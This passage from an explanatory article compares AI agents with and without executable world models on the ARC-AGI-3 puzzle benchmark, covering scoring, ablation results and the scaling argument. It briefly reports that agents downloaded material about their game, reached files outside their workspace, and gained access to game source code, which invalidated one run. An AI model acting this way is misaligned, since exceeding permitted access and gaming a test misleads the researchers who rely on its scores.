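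Most users of a household robot would never open its Python files. They would see messages such as "Move closer to a table", which a language model wrote when it turned the rule into code. These messages can serve as what Lipton calls "post-hoc" explanations, which convey useful information without showing how a model works. A message can also be wrong when the prediction is right, as with the advice to put food in the microwave before heating it. Users who see only the message can't compare it with the code, as a developer can.

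## Do stronger language models still need explicit models?

Many of the systems described so far used language models that newer ones have long since surpassed. NeSyS reported its gains on models with one and four billion parameters. GAVEL's repairs also helped much larger models, but only compared with a single plan written without feedback. A better test is to give successive generations of language models the same task, with and without an explicit world model. Researchers have done this twice with ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games for which Tycho's builder wrote its programs.

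### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Players get no instructions in these games, and later levels often add new mechanics. The 25 public games have 183 levels. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*, another 55 games are "semi-private" and 55 are fully private, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, publishes only overall scores for them.

The score rewards finishing levels and using few actions. If the median person needed h actions for a level and the agent finished it in a actions, the level earns

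e = min(115, 100 × (h/a)²)

points. An unfinished level earns nothing. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so fast levels can make up for slow ones but not for missing ones.

Suppose a game has three levels that people finish in 20 actions each. An agent finishes the first in 20 actions and the second in 40, and never finishes the third. It scores (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25. Experiments count as actions too, so a world model should be valuable because it lets the agent try moves in simulation without lowering its score.

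### Four agents that could all run code

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of each game, checks it against everything observed so far, regularly simplifies it and uses it to plan. On the public games, the agent scored 41.29 with GPT-5.4 and 58.12 with GPT-5.5. Because it used all these steps together, the scores don't show which of them helped.

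In July 2026, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tested the parts of the design separately by comparing four agents. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to keep a Python model and planning code, with no required structure. The third also received regular prompts to replace special cases in its code with general rules. The fourth also received templates for its code, along with programs that replayed every recorded attempt and reported each cell where a predicted frame differed from the real one.

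All four agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same access to files, a command line and Python. The experiment tested whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a program that contains its beliefs about the game, rather than from being able to write code at all. The first agent could therefore still write a short script to search for a route, use it once and discard it.

The table shows results for the weakest and strongest settings, where "high" and "xhigh" are levels of reasoning effort. Token counts are in millions and weighted by OpenAI's prices, so an input token counts as a sixth of an output token, or a sixtieth if the provider had cached it.

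| Agent | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.5, xhigh | Tokens, GPT-5.4 | Tokens, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | 34.16 | 72.51 | 81 | 68 |
| Executable model | 33.54 | 69.70 | 66 | 74 |
| Plus simplification | 30.60 | 73.09 | 127 | 163 |
| Plus replay verification | 39.16 | 74.78 | 148 | 222 |

A better language model with more reasoning doubled the scores, while the choice of agent changed them by only a few points. Requiring a program without any way to check it sometimes lowered the score, as with GPT-5.5 at high effort, where it fell from 58.85 to 51.16. The agent with verification scored highest in all four settings. Its lead over the agent with text notes was 5.0, 13.1, 6.8 and 2.3 points from the weakest setting to the strongest, which shows no clear trend.

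Rodionov then ran slightly updated versions of the first and last agents with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agent | Effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 |
| Replay verification | xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text notes | max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Replay verification | max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the agent with text notes completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. Verification saved another 23% of the actions but used more than three times as many tokens.

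Each agent played each game only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. In one game, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.76, but it scored between 47.62 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. If it had matched the text agent's 90.56 there, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, a change larger than its lead. The verification agent also used templates and simplification, so the replay check may not explain all of its gains.

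GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included the games. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and cut off internet access, partly because an agent in an earlier version of the test had apparently identified its game and downloaded material about it. But a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. Scores on the public games are now so close to 100 that they leave little room to show an advantage.

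### Tycho with and without a program

Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using Tycho, all with Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy here is the share of transitions the program predicted correctly before the agent acted.

| Who maintains the program? | Score | Levels completed | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| The actor | 85.36 | 162 | 14% | $7,660 |
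| A builder, when the actor asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16% | about $6,510 |
| A builder, automatically after failed checks | 83.07 | 162 | 88% | about $9,020 |

The version with by far the most accurate programs scored the lowest of the three that used programs, partly because its programs were often unavailable. They ran before only 52% of actions, compared with 84% to 89% for the other two versions. Repairs also used up the agent's budget, and five of its games ended because it reached the limit on language-model calls. The version in which the actor decided when to call the builder beat the one without a program by 9.4 points, and its lead stayed at or above 7.6 points when any single game was removed. As before, each version played each game once.

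*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) reports scores of 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5 for an agent that extends WorldCoder, compared with 1.5% and 0.5% for the two language models alone. But the comparison mixes two sets of games. Lehmann and colleagues list Opus 4.8's score in ARC Prize's standard test as 1.52% on the semi-private games and 4.79% on the public ones. Tycho reached 79.07% with Opus 4.8 and no world model, so most of the rise can come from giving the language model a searchable record of past play, a place to keep notes and the ability to run code.

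OPINE-World's own experiments isolate a more specific benefit. The agent counts what happened each time it applied an action to a type of object in a given context. Since the games aren't random, mixed results mean that it has missed some distinction. It ranks what to test next by

priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of observations).

If clicking a red tile has had the same effect ten times, the priority is 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09. If it has had two different effects five times each, the priority is 0.55. A tile clicked only once gets 0.5, so the agent returns both to actions it has rarely tried and to actions whose effects have varied.

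Without these counts, the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4 to 58.2. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the agent with the counts discovered 920 distinct effects and the agent without them discovered 449. Both wrote programs that covered nearly everything they had seen (99.9% and 96.4%). The agent without the counts was held back by the actions it did not try, so better coding would not have helped it much.

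Courtis and colleagues also found that, in five games, the agent learned with fewer actions and tokens when it kept notes in ordinary language alongside its program. In the notes, the agent can record an untested guess, such as that a colour might matter, without having to settle on one rule as it must in the program.

### Newer models, and programs nobody required

In a later study, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the Tycho comparison with four current models and three runs per version. Every version, including those without a program, now averaged at least 98.68, so only actions and costs could still distinguish them. The table gives totals for the 25 games.

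| Language model | Actions, no program | Actions, automatic repair | Cost, no program | Cost, automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

The shortest known solutions take 5,499 actions in total, so there was still room to use fewer actions. Automatic repair reduced actions for all four models, but GPT-6.2 Sol achieved most of that saving much more cheaply when the actor could write a program but didn't have to. It then used 6,623 actions at a cost of $35. That is about 2 cents for each action saved, compared with 26 cents under automatic repair. The remaining difference in actions between the two methods is within the noise.

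The two model families used this freedom differently. GPT-6.2 Sol took 34% of its actions from plans computed with its own program, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 4%. When they could call a builder, the shares rose to 40% and 46%. The Claude models almost never used the world-model tools unless the system forced a repair. In twelve runs with the tools available, they called the builder once. However, they wrote their own search code, which these counts leave out, so they weren't relying on intuition alone.

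ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a clearer case of unprompted programming. GPT-6 Astra had a sandbox for running code and wrote its own tools for each game. For tu93, the game with the exploding patrols, it first wrote a maze solver, then one program for combat, another for patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it observed. This is close to the design that WorldCoder's developers built by hand in 2024.

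Controlled comparisons are also difficult because agents sometimes write programs without being asked. In *Kepler*, Wu (2026) describes another agent that keeps an executable model, and tried to measure the value of its tools by removing them. The agents in the control group rebuilt the tools, which ruined the experiment. This isn't good evidence that they would have invented the tools from scratch, because they could reach files outside their workspace. Rodionov's text agent has a similar problem as a control, because it wasn't required to write a program but may often have written one.

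### Games the models had not seen

Scores on the public games can overstate an agent's ability if its developers tuned it on those games. The semi-private games are a better test, and results on them changed within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Language model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score |
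|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

Some of this jump comes from a change in the test. ARC Prize's standard setup gives a model no tools and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress old parts of the conversation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts such settings if any customer can use them and they weren't made for ARC-AGI-3.

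On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with notes alone, at a cost of about $26,000. With its reasoning retained, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also had its reasoning retained when it scored 100%.

So the leading models can solve these games without maintaining an executable world model, though they do keep something that resembles a symbolic one. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand of its own. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms identified by colour. Another note records a turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction the player is facing. No program executes this shorthand or compares it with the game.

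The readable notes also worked less well as memory than the retained reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see. If that reasoning contained a world model, nobody outside OpenAI could inspect it. The comparison shows that the best-performing agent isn't always the most readable one. It doesn't test code against neural reasoning, because the notes were short, unlike the retained reasoning.

Tycho, OPINE-World and Rodionov's agents have no published scores on the semi-private games, so it is unclear whether their advantages on the public games carry over. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, which ARC Prize itself says does not represent the real world well.

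### The argument from scale

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, systems built on researchers' own knowledge repeatedly lost to general methods that improved with more computation. If the same pattern holds for agent planning, language models will learn to do what hand-designed rules, graphs and checks do now.

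Tycho's results fit this prediction well. Adding a program raised its best version's score by 9.4 points with Opus 4.8, but by no more than 1 point with any of the newer models. Wu also reports that NVIDIA's AVO agent scored 100 on the public games after its developers had decided against programmatic world models.

Hand-designed components can also make an agent perform worse. With Claude Opus 5, Kepler scored 97.78 in its first form and 94.01 after Wu added stricter rules about when to stop and start over. Its score on one game fell from 82.16 to 14.29, and two of the new safeguards contradicted each other, which left the agent unable to move. In a later version, a bug in the surrounding software blocked the agent from playing solutions it had already found. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry in a competition for much smaller systems that had a generator of candidate actions and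 an arbiter to choose among them, but achieved its best run with both switched off.

It is too early to conclude that explicit models are obsolete, though. Scores near 100 leave little room for improvement, but the newer models took about 4% to 15% fewer actions when they used a program (for the Claude models, only under automatic repair). Small models are also far from being able to replace explicit models. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 2.55%. Faisal reports that the winner of the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning entries can all run offline, reached 72.56%. People who need a cheap or local model are therefore still in the situation NeSyS was designed for.

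Sutton's argument is also weaker against programs that an agent writes for itself. He recommended two general methods, learning and search. An agent uses both when it infers a game's rules from experience, writes them as code and uses that code to search for a route. His argument is stronger against the parts people design in advance, such as Kepler's stopping rules or a fixed schedule of repairs.

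### Are explicit checks cheap, repeatable and independent?

The case for keeping explicit checks is that they take little compute to run, return the same result for the same input, and don't share the predictor's mistakes.

Checking the program takes little compute, but keeping it good enough to be worth checking takes a lot. Rodionov's verification agent used 1.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the text agent. Falling prices make the extra tokens easier to afford. Lehmann and colleagues paid the equivalent of $2,986 for a perfect public score with Claude Opus 5, and about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol less than four months later. But lower prices also make it cheaper to let the language model reason without a program.

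Repeatability has at least helped catch errors in the experiments themselves. One version of Kepler scored 100 on Wu's computer but 94.42 when ARC Prize's server replayed the same actions, because two games contained clicks outside the grid that the local software had accepted. Wu's audits also showed that an earlier perfect run was invalid because the agent had gained access to the games' source code. The final version still scored 100 when replayed, but that score covers only the last, polished attempt at each game. The scored levels took 7,292 actions, while Wu's records of the whole campaign contain at least 13,688.

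Independence is the strongest of the three arguments, although the language model that plays the game usually writes the program too, so both can contain the same error. But the recorded frames come from the game, so a mismatch between them and the program is evidence of an error even if the language model shares it. WALL-E's results also support this argument, since a language model that checked plans without learned rules added almost nothing.

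Agreement with the record is much weaker evidence, as the chess programs with the missing rule showed. A record can also leave out the fact an agent needs. In one game, Kepler's agent failed to solve the last level in 19 sessions that recorded only the frames after all movement had stopped. It needed a rule about how objects were deflected, which was visible only in the animation frames in between. The agent found the rule after Wu supplied those frames, though it also had its earlier notes to build on.

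The value of such checks depends on the consequences of a mistake. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong move loses a few points and at worst forces a restart of the level, so it is hard to justify spending 25 cents to avoid one action, as automatic repair did with Claude Fable 5.2. Spending that much would be well worth it for a robot that needs half a minute for each action and can break what it picks up.
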